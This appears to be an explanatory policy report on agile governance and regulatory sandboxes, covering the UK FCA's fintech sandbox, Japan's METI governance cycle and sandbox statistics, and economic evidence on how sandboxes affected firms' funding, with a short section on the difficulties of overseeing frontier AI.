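# Agile governance and regulatory sandboxes as a model for frontier AI oversight

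## What are agile governance, soft law and regulatory sandboxes?

Agile governance is a way of regulating in repeated cycles, in which government, firms and the public set goals, act on them, evaluate the results and revise the rules. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, often while the regulator waives or clarifies some rules. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and commitments that no court or agency can directly enforce, unlike hard law, which imposes binding duties backed by orders, penalties or liability.

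Agile governance, soft law and regulatory sandboxes often appear together. In 2021 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a recommendation on agile regulation. According to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, the recommendation also urges governments to run more supervised trials.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, 2022) describes agile governance as two loops. In the inner loop, an organisation designs rules, technology and responsibilities to reach a goal, puts them into practice, checks whether they achieved it and fixes what failed. In the outer loop, it reconsiders the goal, because new risks, new technology or a new law elsewhere may have made it the wrong one. Both companies and ministries run these loops. METI wants firms to help write and monitor the rules they live under, and wants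 government to bring the parties together and give firms reasons to share what they know. In conventional regulation, by contrast, a ministry writes detailed duties for one industry, looks for breaches and punishes them.

Each of the three ideas can be used without the others. A sandbox, for example, can rest entirely on hard law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom and made the sandbox famous, can waive its rules for a test only because an act of Parliament allows it. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the agency must first be satisfied that following the rule would unduly burden the firm or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and that the waiver would not harm the agency's objectives. Utah has a similar arrangement for AI. A 2024 state law lets a new office relax state rules for pilot projects for up to two years,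 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*.

Soft law can be slow to change. An industry code that its drafters reopen once a decade is still soft law, and so is a pledge that can't be changed until every signatory agrees, which could take longer than passing a statute. By contrast, a regulator with a statutory waiver power can alter one firm's binding duties without going back to parliament. A regulator that runs a sandbox but never revisits the rules afterwards is offering firms a testing service, perhaps a good one, but isn't practising agile governance.

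### The problem of timing

The usual argument for agile governance, soft law and regulatory sandboxes starts with David Collingridge, who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, in a passage reproduced in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is clear, people and businesses have built their habits and investments around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. Regulators therefore face the Collingridge dilemma, in which they must either act early and guess what is needed or act late and dismantle what is already established.

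The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than lawmakers do. Figures in METI's report illustrate this. German engineers built a petrol car in 1886, and the authorities introduced a traffic law for cars in 1909. That took 23 years, but cars also spread slowly. The first iPhone appeared in 2007, and about 15 years later more than 80% of the public owned a smartphone. If smartphone rules had also taken 23 years, they would have arrived after most people already owned one.

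Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem are closely related but call for different remedies, although the Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, treats the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem. Faster legislation would solve the pacing problem but not the early half of the dilemma, because a legislature that could pass a law overnight still would not know what the technology was going to do. METI adds that private firms now hold far more of the relevant information than governments, so even a regulator that acts quickly and at the right time depends on evidence from the companies it regulates.

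A supervised trial is meant to provide that evidence early, while the product has few users and the rules are still easy to change. How well this works depends on what the regulator wants to find out. A trial with a few hundred customers can show that they misread a screen or that payments arrive late. But the FCA deliberately kept its tests small so that they would not endanger the financial system, and harms that appear only when ten million people rely on a product will still be discovered late.

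### How a sandbox works, step by step

Schemes differ, but most roughly follow the FCA's process. A firm proposes a test, and staff check the proposal against published criteria. The FCA asks whether the product serves the financial industry, whether it is really new, whether consumers would benefit, whether the firm needs a sandbox to test it, and whether the firm has researched the rules and the risks. Of the 146 firms that applied to the first two rounds, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to testing, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017).

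Next come the conditions. A case officer and the firm agree on the size of the test, what they will measure, what the firm must report and how to protect customers. The FCA has four legal tools for this stage:

- a restricted authorisation, which is a licence that covers the test and nothing more;
- individual guidance on how existing rules apply to the product;
- a letter promising that the FCA will take no enforcement action over the test, so long as the firm keeps to the agreed terms;
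- a waiver, which is permission to operate without meeting a named rule, for a set time and under set conditions.

The FCA used restricted authorisations more than any other sandbox tool, including the waiver, which people tend to think of as central. A no-action letter binds only the regulator, so customers keep their claims against the firm. Safeguards vary with the product. The FCA often made firms that sent money abroad through a digital currency guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. When software gave investment advice, a qualified adviser reviewed the advice.

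The firm then runs the trial, usually with real customers. The FCA's test periods last six months; worldwide, they range from two weeks to two years, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020). The firm reports during the trial, and in its original plan the FCA reserved the right to close a trial. Every firm also needs an exit plan so that it can stop at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One early participant used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up.

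When the trial ends, the firm writes a final report and the FCA reviews it. In other schemes, the supervising agency writes the report. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this report may go only to legislators or other officials, in which case outsiders learn little from the trial.

The last step, which often doesn't happen, is regulatory learning, meaning a change in rules, guidance or supervision that can be traced to evidence from a trial. The FCA's 2015 flow chart has seven stages, ending with the firm's decision whether to launch its product, and it has no stage at which the regulator reconsiders a rule. The FCA was free to do so, but the procedure did not require it. The OECD reports that even South Korea, which has run such trials in many sectors, finds it hard to turn results into better rules.

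### Waivers, advice and test facilities

The word "sandbox" covers at least three different services. In one, the regulator relaxes the rules. Utah's office, for example, can exempt a firm from state regulations, cap its fines or give it time to fix a violation. A regulator can relax only the rules it has authority over, so Utah cannot excuse anyone from Californian or federal law, and the FCA in 2015 could not waive requirements that came from the European Union.

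Other regulators give only advice. The French data protection authority has no power to suspend European privacy law, so its sandbox offers firms and public bodies close guidance on how to comply. In one project it worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a text-generating tool for jobseekers. It then recommended standard prompts that discourage users from entering personal details.

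A third group supplies data, computing power or expert testers. In 2015 the FCA proposed a similar "virtual sandbox", in which firms would try out products on shared data without entering the market or putting customers at risk. The FCA also recognised that it might have less oversight of the testing and that nobody could observe customers who didn't know they were in a test.

Published statistics use slightly different categories. The Datasphere Initiative, a research group that tracks these schemes, counts 49 regulatory AI sandboxes, 23 operational ones that provide test facilities, and 18 hybrids in *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026). Its regulatory category includes both waivers and advice, so readers cannot tell from the figure of 49 how many regulators relax a rule.

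"Sandbox" also has an older meaning in computing, where it is an isolated environment in which engineers can run suspicious code without risk to the machine or the network around it. The World Bank traces the regulatory term to this one, but the borrowing is a bit misleading. A regulatory sandbox of the FCA's kind releases a product into the world on a small scale, and relies on promises and legal conditions on the firm, rather than isolation, to limit the damage. An AI model could be in either kind of sandbox, or both, but the protection they offer is quite different.

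### Where sandboxes came from

Regulators ran supervised trials well before they called them sandboxes. In the Philippines, Smart Money launched in 2001 and GCash in 2004, letting people hold and send money by mobile phone. The central bank had no rules for such services but let the companies operate while it watched, an approach known as test-and-learn. In *The Philippines* (2025), GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, dates this approach from 2000 until 2009, when licensing for e-money issuers began. In *Accelerating Innovation*, central bank staff Galvez, Torda and Hao count the 2009 e-money rules among its early gains. The trials thus led to binding rules without a formal sandbox. The bank set one up only in 2022 and had received 13 applications by mid-2024.

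In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau started Project Catalyst in 2012, which the World Bank regards as the first appearance of the sandbox idea in financial regulation. The British government's science office then recommended a sandbox for financial technology (fintech), and the Treasury asked the FCA to study it. The FCA published its plan in November 2015 and took the first applications in June 2016. The idea then spread quickly, and by 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, about 70% of them in emerging and developing economies.

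The Datasphere Initiative now counts 263 sandboxes of all kinds in 93 countries. It classes 90 of them, in 39 countries, as AI sandboxes, including 17 in the United States and 11 in the United Kingdom. More should follow, because the European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox.

The AI count includes schemes where AI is one of several technologies being tested, such as Japan's general-purpose sandbox. The oldest entry is a US Food and Drug Administration computing platform that the agency does not call an AI sandbox. The group's previous count, from early 2025, found 31 sandboxes, but according to its current count, 69 of the 90 had already opened by the end of 2024. Much of the apparent growth therefore comes from a broader count. Some listed schemes may also have little activity. The World Bank describes regulators who opened a sandbox, found no firm ready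 to test anything, and had to close it.

### What frontier AI adds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Its overseers have to do some things that the FCA did not. They have to detect dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, which a developer may not have intended or noticed. They have to know what happens inside a handful of powerful companies, partly because of internal deployment, where a developer uses a model within the company before or without releasing it and no customer is there to complain. They also have to be able to stop or correct a model before it does harm. It is far from clear who in government could do this. After a November 2025 webinar with experts from seven countries, the OECD listed as an open question how public institutions could build the expertise to supervise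 sandboxes that include frontier-level systems.

Frontier AI developers may also have little reason to join a sandbox. Most of the start-ups in the FCA's sandbox joined because they could not legally test their products without authorisation. The sandbox gave them a quicker way into the market and let the regulator observe them. If no binding rule restricts an AI developer, the regulator has no relief to offer in exchange for access. Advice and computing power attract small firms, but probably appeal much less to companies that train frontier models.

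Three tests help to judge any such scheme, whether for payment apps or frontier models. One is whether it resists regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Sandboxes put officials and firms in close contact for months, and the FCA justified its sandbox partly as a way to keep Britain ahead as Europe's centre for financial technology. So it matters who gets in, on what terms, and whom the later rules favour.

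Another is learning speed, meaning how long evidence from a trial takes to change a rule compared with how fast the technology develops. The Philippine central bank issued its e-money rules five years after GCash appeared. That delay was tolerable for mobile payments, but five years covers several generations of AI models.

The remaining test is enforcement, meaning what the regulator can do when a firm refuses to cooperate. The FCA could close a trial or decline to lift the restrictions on a licence, and a firm without a full licence could not carry on as it liked. A regulator with only soft law can repeat its request but cannot compel the firm to comply.

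## How does Japan's agile governance work, and what has its sandbox produced?

Japan's version of agile governance comes from a study group that METI set up in 2019, whose members included law professors, economists and company executives. The group's first report, *Governance Innovation* (2020), argued that conventional regulation had suited a society that changed slowly, where people rather than software made decisions and most business stayed within national borders. The second report, in July 2021, introduced agile governance and its cycle. The third, in January 2022, covered how to put the cycle into practice, including incentives and penalties.

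### The cycle, step by step

METI laid out six steps in 2021. Construction machinery driven by AI, which the ministry uses as an example of safety technology, can illustrate all of them:

1. Analyse the conditions and risks. Skilled operators are retiring and builders are short of workers, but a machine without a driver could hit someone.
2. Set goals with the people affected. The builder, its workers, the machine's maker and the insurer list the likely benefits and harms and settle on a balance between them.
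3. Design the system. This covers technology (sensors that stop the machine when a person comes near), rules (a zone that people may not enter) and organisation (someone whose job is to watch the data).
4. Operate it. The builder monitors the machine in real time, discloses its goals and results, and gives anyone it harms a way to complain and seek redress.
5. Evaluate the results against the goals. If the sensors miss people in heavy rain, the builder goes back to step 3.
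6. Analyse the conditions again. If several firms' machines start to share one site, the old goal may no longer be good enough, and everyone returns to step 2.

Steps 3 to 5 make up the inner loop, and step 6 completes the outer one. The inner loop is close to ordinary quality management, as METI acknowledges. The outer loop is more demanding, especially for a ministry, because it requires reconsidering a rule's purpose as well as its wording.

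Firms have the leading role. They choose how to meet a legal goal and explain their choice in public, which METI calls "comply and explain". The government convenes them and designs the incentives, while communities and individuals act as evaluators through product reviews, consultations and online platforms. In 2020, for instance, the city of Kakogawa became the first in Japan to adopt Decidim, free software that collects residents' views on policy.

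The public's role looks like the weakest part of the design. METI concedes that public comments have had too little effect on how Japan is run, and that users struggle to find out what a company does with their data. If the public can't check the firms, the government has to, but METI's case for agile governance rests on the premise that the government lacks information.

### Where the model relies on binding law

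METI relies heavily on guidelines, but the full model also includes binding law. It starts with goal-based regulation, meaning law that sets the outcome a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. Firms, experts and officials then draft non-binding guidelines and standards that describe ways of reaching the goal.

Japan already had some rules of this kind. Under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, a plant must normally shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, according to METI, a plant with real-time data and advanced risk management has been able to run for up to eight years without stopping, although it must still carry out inspections. A law in force since 2021 requires large digital platforms to disclose their trading terms and send the economy minister an assessment of their own conduct. The minister publishes a review of the assessment, but any improvements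 that follow are voluntary.

The most unusual proposals concern accidents. Japanese law mostly asks whether a firm broke a specific duty. METI thinks this gives firms a bad incentive, because their safest course is to follow the rules to the letter and do no further risk management. In 2020 METI suggested that when an unpredictable AI system causes an accident, the law should reward firms for helping the investigation instead of looking for an individual to blame. The 2022 report turned this into a system of sanctions:

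- Those responsible for the product would face strict criminal liability, so prosecutors would not have to prove negligence.
- If the accident came from a foreseeable risk, the firm would hand over information and compensate the victims.
- If the risk was unforeseeable, prosecutors would defer the case so long as the firm shared information, helped the investigators and promised improvements. A public fund would compensate the victims.
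- A firm that refused to cooperate, or broke its promises, would face prosecution, large fines and the loss of its product's certification.

Much depends on what counts as foreseeable. In METI's flow chart, the test is whether the accident fell within the "foreseen" scope of risks, which could reward a firm for not looking hard for them. The accompanying text refers to foreseeable risks, which is fairer to victims but revives the old dispute over what a careful firm should have known. The problem would be acute for products that often surprise their makers, as AI systems do.

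As an exception, METI also accepts that the law may set detailed rules where an accident could be as serious as one at a nuclear power plant.

The non-binding parts of this programme have advanced much further than the binding ones. In December 2021, the Cabinet adopted agile governance as one of five principles for digital reform. Japan's AI guidelines for business were also developed quickly. An expert panel first met in October 2023, the ministries issued version 1.0 in April 2024, and they had revised it twice by March 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ時代に対応する規制・制度改革の在り方* (2026), reference materials on regulation in the AI era.

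Japan has moved more slowly on liability. In 2026, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, which advises the prime minister, still listed the lack of liability and redress rules for autonomous AI among Japan's structural problems in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai, Nakamuro et al., 2026). They also found that Japan's enforcement in digital and AI matters does not always match that of other countries. One of the seven, Ochiai Takafumi, sat on METI's study group in 2020.

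This unevenness fits Oberlaender's reading in *Japan's Developing Agile Governance*, which studies the METI reports as background to Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025. Oberlaender found that the reports borrow the international language of trustworthy AI but put flexibility and competitiveness first, and that they do not resolve the trade-off between adaptability and legal certainty.

### How the sandbox works

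METI's model depends on evidence for rewriting rules, and the sandbox is one of the main sources of it. The sandbox predates the reports. A productivity law created it as a temporary measure in June 2018, and a revision of the Act on Strengthening Industrial Competitiveness made it permanent in June 2021, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *規制のサンドボックス制度（新技術等実証制度）について*. Firms in any sector can use it, whereas the FCA's sandbox covers only finance.

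A firm first consults the Cabinet Secretariat, which is the single point of contact for all the ministries. It then submits a plan to the ministers responsible for its industry and for the rule that hinders its project. A committee of experts examines the plan, and the ministers decide whether to approve it, in principle within two months of the formal application. If they do, the firm runs the trial and reports the results.

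The Cabinet Secretariat's *Japan's Regulatory Sandbox* lists three criteria for approval. The plan must suit the government's policy for the scheme, the trial must be likely to run smoothly, and nothing in the plan may violate existing law. The last criterion may seem to conflict with the Secretariat's Japanese description of the sandbox, in which firms test without the existing rules applying to them, but it matches the English one, in which they test under limited conditions that conform to the rules. The two descriptions are consistent if the firm needs no waiver because it has limited the place, period and participants until the rule no longer covers the test.

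Japan's sandbox law also requires a step that the FCA's original procedure lacked. After a trial, ministers must review the rule and take whatever legal or other measures are needed to abolish or relax it. The law does not require them to tighten a rule if a trial uncovers a new danger, though they can presumably do so under their ordinary powers.

Two other schemes under the same competitiveness act do different jobs:

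- The grey-zone inquiry system answers a question. A firm describes its planned business and asks whether a rule applies to it, without testing anything. On 12 February 2026, for example, a firm asked about a program that identifies the internet addresses of cyberattackers, and it had its answer on 5 March.
- The new-business exception system grants something close to a waiver. It relaxes a rule for one company at a time, provided that the company ensures safety in some other way.

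Firms can also use Japan's no-action letter to find out in advance whether a particular law applies to a particular act. It differs from the FCA's no-action letter.

### From campus scooters to the Road Traffic Act

Electric scooters went through the sandbox and then the new-business exception system. The Cabinet Secretariat lists two scooter-sharing companies, Mobby Ride and Luup, as sandbox participants. In the trials, people rode scooters on university campuses without a driver's licence. Campus roads are private, so the trials could go ahead under existing law, but the roads are similar enough to public ones for the results to be useful.

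Campus trials can show whether beginners manage to steer and brake, but they are a poor guide to riding on a street full of cars. The new-business exception then let the companies take their scooters onto public roads. According to the Cabinet Secretariat, parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in April 2022, and the amendment took effect 15 months later, in July 2023. The sandbox had opened in June 2018, so less than four years passed between the first trial and the amendment.

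The sandbox therefore provided only the first piece of evidence, and the test closest to real use took place under a different scheme. Without that scheme, parliament would have had to legislate for public roads based only on evidence from campus riding.

The Secretariat's other main example, which is less visible, concerns businesses that sell debts their customers owe them. The seller has to notify the customer or get the customer's consent, and the buyer needs proof of the date in case the seller has sold the same debt twice. Japanese law traditionally required a paper document with an officially certified date, which is awkward for a fully online service. Sandbox trials led to a special rule for such notices, which the government included in the 2021 revision that made the sandbox permanent. Banks and technology companies, including Mitsubishi UFJ Trust and Mizuho, have since used the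 sandbox again to test notices recorded on a blockchain, hoping to qualify for the special rule later.

In this case, a trial produced a rule and the rule prompted new trials, which is probably the closest the sandbox has come to METI's cycle. It helped that the rule was technical and had few opponents, and that a suitable bill was already going through parliament.

### How many firms have used it

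By 25 February 2025 ministers had approved 32 sandbox plans with 151 participants, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. By the end of March 2026 they had approved one more plan, from one firm, bringing the totals to 33 and 152. Only one of the 33 plans involved AI. It was probably a coffee vending machine, the only project labelled AI on the Secretariat's English list.

METI's totals are lower because it counts only the plans for which its own minister was one of the competent ministers. METI's *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果（令和8年1月～3月）* (2026) gives 21 approvals in all and none in fiscal 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026). The other 12 plans went through other ministries. METI's zero therefore doesn't mean that the government approved no plans that year, although the national figure is barely higher.

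The number of participants is a poor guide to the scheme's popularity. METI's 21 plans involved 23 firms, which leaves about 129 firms for the other 12 plans, so a few of those plans must have included many firms each. The 129 is approximate because METI and the Cabinet Office count firms differently. For the same 16 new-business exceptions, METI reports 28 firms and the Cabinet Office reports 20.

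Kiuchi Minoru, the minister for regulatory reform, told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that about half of the approved trials had turned into a business within roughly a year, as Ochiai and colleagues report. According to the Cabinet Office, three of the 33 trials led to regulatory reform. There may be fewer than three distinct reforms, because two companies tested scooters and their trials may count separately. A trial can also be useful if it shows that a rule should stay as it is. Still, the sandbox has done much better at getting products to market than at changing rules, although ministers are meant to pursue both under the law.

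### Why approvals fell

The Cabinet Office published yearly figures in June 2026:

| Year | Consultations | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 120 | 2 |
| 2019 | 74 | 11 |
| 2020 | 28 | 6 |
| 2021 | 38 | 2 |
| 2022 | 47 | 8 |
| 2023 | 75 | 2 |
| 2024 | 64 | 0 |
| 2025 | 40 | 2 |

Low demand doesn't explain the fall in approvals very well. Interest collapsed after the first two years but then recovered, and more firms came for advice in 2023 than in 2019. Yet ministers approved 11 plans in 2019 and two in 2023. There were 29 approvals for 307 consultations (about 9%) from 2018 to 2022, and four for 179 (about 2%) from 2023 to 2025. Approvals lag behind consultations, but comparing each year's approvals with the previous year's consultations gives almost the same drop.

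The time and effort of applying better explain why numbers have always been low. Approval takes 257 days on average, including consultation, though a few very slow cases raise the average and the median is 134. Singapore promises a decision within 21 days in its fast-track sandbox for finance. In a METI survey from February 2023, half of the sandbox users who replied complained that the process was slow, and half that the forms were burdensome. However, only 14 firms replied, and METI surveyed only firms with approved plans, leaving out those that gave up, which might well have been harsher.

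But a burdensome procedure can explain a fall in approvals only if it became more burdensome, and the Cabinet Office does not break down waiting times by year. Firms were already complaining about the forms after a year with eight approvals.

Some firms may have found other routes, but METI's figures show no sign of a large move to the grey-zone system after 2022. That system is more popular than the sandbox, with 302 answers in METI's count, and a firm that learns that no rule stands in its way does not need a sandbox. Some sandbox consultations that went no further may have been resolved this way. A large shift would probably have raised the number of grey-zone answers, but METI counted 15 in fiscal 2025, against an average of roughly 25 a year since the system began in 2014. It granted no new-business exceptions that year. The grey-zone system also loses most of its applicants early. Of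 125 firms that sought advice between June 2024 and March 2026, 21 made a formal inquiry and 18 received an answer.

Sector laws also allow testing that these statistics don't count. Japan tests drones and self-driving vehicles largely under aviation and traffic rules, for example, and drug companies have long used clinical trials.

Ochiai and colleagues suggest two more explanations. One is a vicious circle in which a ministry wants proof of safety before it permits a trial, but the firm needs the trial to get the proof. The other is that the scheme demands such tight legal reasoning that only some firms can realistically attempt it, which makes sense because every plan has to stay within existing law. The first firms may have picked the cases that were easy to fit around a rule, leaving harder ones for later firms. This is a guess, but it fits the falling approval rate better than low demand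 does.

The other explanation is specific to AI. Some new services reach Japanese users through large foreign companies' chatbots before anyone has settled whether they comply with Japanese law. A company that can launch like this has little reason to spend eight months asking for permission, and its more cautious competitors fall behind while they wait. A single AI project in eight years is about what we would expect if many AI firms either see no rule blocking them or launch without asking.

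Nobody can decide between these explanations properly, because the government did not systematically record why consultations failed.

### What the government decided in 2026

The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council took up the problem in its annual report, *規制改革推進に関する答申* (2026), submitted on 29 June. The Cabinet adopted the Council's proposals as policy on 21 July. In its *規制改革実施計画* (2026), the government's yearly plan for regulatory reform, the Cabinet admits that many ministries make little use of the sandbox and related schemes, that procedures take too long, that few consultations end in approval and that the forms are burdensome.

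Ministries must now report twice a year how many consultations, applications and approvals they have handled, with dates. They must also report cases that have failed or have stalled for a set period, and the plan suggests three months. The Cabinet Office will publish the totals, and the council can summon a ministry to explain itself. The offices that run the sandbox have until March 2027 to decide how to speed up approvals, especially for AI.

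Publicity of this kind seems to have worked before, though perhaps less well than the official figures suggest. In November 2023, about 40% of open grey-zone consultations had lasted more than 180 days. After the government began publishing the numbers, the share fell to about 20%. The Cabinet Office credits publication for the change, but some of the improvement comes from a different way of counting. The earlier figure covers only cases still open on a given day, which overrepresents slow ones, while the later figure covers every case received over almost two years, including those that finished quickly.

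The plan also tries to speed up rule-making. Expert panels on AI and other fast-moving technology must set a deadline in advance, preferably well within a year, and need not reach unanimity. Ministries should draft laws so that the details are easy to update, and use guidelines to clarify how existing law applies. The Cabinet Office offers as a model the Telecommunications Business Act, which lists what network equipment must achieve, such as protecting the secrecy of communications, and leaves the technical standards to a ministerial order. This is much like the goal-based regulation METI described in 2020, except that the standards are binding instead of voluntary.

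A single contact point will direct AI firms to the right ministry and track each request until a rule changes. Officials will also look for a way to fund trials when a ministry has no budget for them.

Ochiai and colleagues welcomed these measures but wanted to go further. They argued that faster handling won't help firms that can't meet the sandbox's requirement for legal precision. They would prefer that more sector laws explicitly permit experiments, as Japan's pharmaceutical law does for clinical trials and its radio law does for experimental stations. They also want firms that follow government AI guidelines to have more legal certainty.

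In return, they called for stronger penalties and more capable enforcement, arguing that flexible rules are unfair to honest firms if others can ignore them. The July plan's measures on AI-era regulation include faster approvals, better records and more adaptable laws, but none on penalties or enforcement.

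## Did fintech sandboxes help firms, consumers or regulators?

Japan kept poor records of its sandbox, but economists have studied fintech sandboxes in some detail, especially the FCA's. They have mostly measured how much money the firms raised. Commercial databases track investment deals, and better access to finance was one of the FCA's aims. Gains and losses to consumers are much harder to observe, and there is little evidence on them.

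### Funding for British firms

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, started with the 118 firms that the FCA accepted in its first five cohorts, between November 2016 and April 2019. They looked the firms up in PitchBook, a database of investment deals, and dropped large companies and firms with missing information. That left 56 start-ups, whose funding they tracked quarterly from 2014 to mid-2019.

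Their main comparison uses only firms that entered the sandbox. Because cohorts entered at different times, the researchers could compare a firm that entered in 2016 with one that would not enter until 2018. The FCA eventually accepted both, so comparing them avoids much of the difference between firms it accepts and firms it rejects. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in funding for firms that had entered with the change for firms that had not yet entered.

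Entering the sandbox raised a firm's chance of getting money in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average chance of 6.1%. The amount raised went up by about 15%, which the researchers put at $700,000. They then compared 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 fintechs that never entered, matched on age, industry, location, stage of business and the chief executive's sex. The results were almost the same, at 3.3 points and 15.1%.

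The 15% figure is easy to misread as the rise in average funding. If sandbox entry makes a deal 50% more likely and deals stay the same size, average funding should also rise by about 50%. The figure is lower because firms raised nothing in the great majority of quarters and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the result mixes the chance of a deal with its size, and it changes if the money is counted in thousands of dollars instead of millions. The $700,000 is 15% of the average deal, $4.7 million, which a few very large deals probably pull up. Other statistical models designed for data with many zeros also showed a gain, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

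The effect was also short-lived, peaking in the third quarter after entry and disappearing after about two years. Only the first two cohorts had entered at least two years before the study ended, so the estimate of the later decline is based on few firms. If that estimate is right, the sandbox may partly have brought forward money that firms would have raised anyway.

Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helped by reassuring investors who knew little about a firm and by making regulation cheaper to deal with. Small and young firms gained the most, and more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors, who would have had the most to learn about the firms. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help from an FCA case officer.

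### Did the sandbox help firms or select good ones?

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same five cohorts and reached a less favourable conclusion. It paired each sandbox firm with a high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year, with 46 pairs in the sample based on company accounts and 38 in the sample based on fundraising data.

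Hellmann and colleagues found no significant change in firms' size or fundraising after they entered the sandbox. Sandbox firms had 22 employees on average, against 11 at comparison firms, and raised money in 17% of quarters, against 13%, but they were already ahead before they entered. The study concluded that the sandbox mainly selected better firms.

However, their sample is too small to rule out the earlier result. They estimated that entry lowered the chance of raising money by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about eight points to a rise of more than five. The earlier 3.1-point gain is well within that range. When they compared sandbox firms only with one another, staff numbers rose after entry, but the increase was only weakly significant. Hellmann and colleagues attribute at least part of the disagreement to differences in how the two teams adjusted for firms'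 characteristics.

The timing of entry is a problem for both designs. The FCA admits firms that are ready to test, and a start-up that is ready to test is often about to look for investors too. Cornelli and colleagues found no rise in funding before entry, which reduces this concern but does not remove it, because a firm can become ready suddenly. Matching does not solve the problem either, because much of what the FCA judges is the quality of a firm's idea, which no database records. By the end of 2023 the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 applications (27%), according to its *10 Year Anniversary*.

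Hellmann and colleagues also looked for effects on firms outside the sandbox. For each additional sandbox firm in an industry, about 9% more high-growth start-ups appeared there two quarters later, and about 4% more companies raised money after a year. One explanation is that firms copy practices the FCA has already accepted. For example, once the FCA has accepted an online quiz as a way for investors to certify that they understand the risks, any new platform can adopt it.

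This evidence looks weaker than Hellmann and colleagues suggest. They call it strong, but only three of their eight estimates for the year after entry were significant, one of them marginally. The industry categories are also very broad. Of the 46 sandbox firms in the accounts sample, 20 came under computer programming or general IT services, so some of the start-ups that supposedly followed them may have had nothing to do with finance.

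### Comparing countries

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) compared nine countries that had introduced a sandbox by mid-2017, including the United Kingdom, Singapore, Australia and Japan, with nine that had not, including the United States, Germany and South Korea. It used data on 3,296 venture investments, 729 of them in the countries with sandboxes.

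After a country introduced a sandbox, total fintech investment rose by 37.7% on average and the average investment by 86.4%. Both increased more than in the comparison countries, but the number of investments did not change significantly. Investors therefore seem to have made larger deals rather than backed more companies, although the policy was meant to help newcomers.

These increases are hard to attribute to sandboxes. Investors put more than $1 trillion into fintech companies in roughly a decade, according to *Funding for fintechs*, a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, and governments that wanted some of that money probably tried several ways to attract it at once. Goo and Heo adjusted for each country's financial development and capacity for innovation, but nine countries in each group are too few to separate the effect of a sandbox from that of tax breaks, grants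 or publicity. They also counted a sandbox from its announcement if that came first, and dated Britain's to 2015, a year before the FCA admitted any firms. Any effect may have come partly from the signal that a government welcomed fintech.

### Survival and competition

Even a perfect study of funding would not show whether sandboxes help consumers or the economy. Investors fund firms they expect to be profitable, and profit can come from a better product or from customers who don't understand the fees. Admission to the sandbox also signals quality, although the FCA does not try to judge whether a product will be profitable. An investor may choose a firm with the FCA's approval over an equally good one without it, which benefits the chosen firm but not the economy.

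The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) reports that 76% of the firms that tested in the first cohort were still active in the UK about two years later, against 57% of rejected applicants. The FCA had chosen the firms that looked better, so we would expect a gap even if the sandbox did nothing. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues also found, in the published version of *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), that entry improved survival and increased patenting. Their evidence is more convincing than a comparison with rejected applicants, although extra money will keep almost any start-up alive for longer.

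Firms also got their licences sooner. The FCA took about 60% of the usual time to decide applications from insurance intermediaries and payment firms in the sandbox. The FCA acknowledges that this figure excludes the weeks of help firms received before applying.

The FCA most wanted its sandbox to improve competition, because promoting competition is one of its legal objectives. It acknowledged that it could not measure any effect on prices. It found that established banks were launching products like those of the start-ups, but could not show that the start-ups were the cause. Regulators elsewhere gave the World Bank mixed reports, and some worried that a sandbox favours the firms it admits over those it leaves out.

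About half of the FCA's tests involved a partnership between a start-up and an established company. This helped start-ups that had no customers, but a start-up that depends on a bank poses little competitive threat to it. Some had little choice about partnering, because start-ups that wanted to sell their own insurance often couldn't meet the requirements for insurers, even for a small trial, and became intermediaries for existing insurers instead. According to the FCA, banks refused accounts to several other participants, and some could not run their tests as planned. The sandbox helped the regulator see these barriers but could not remove them.

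### What happened to consumers

Some trials went well for customers. HSBC tested an app that moved money into savings automatically. Its users saved about 30% more than in the same month a year earlier and about 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. Another firm sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency, and its best rates were between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative. These tests were short, and people who sign up for a savings app may be unusually keen to save.

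There is little evidence on whether sandboxes harmed consumers. In 2020 the World Bank knew of no country that had recorded a consumer complaint against a sandbox firm. This is only somewhat reassuring, because trials were small and short, and a customer who received bad pension advice may not find out for twenty years. The World Bank suggested surveying customers after each test, which would be better than waiting for complaints. It also found that 70% of regulators had consumer safeguards in their sandboxes, which is surprisingly low for such a basic measure.

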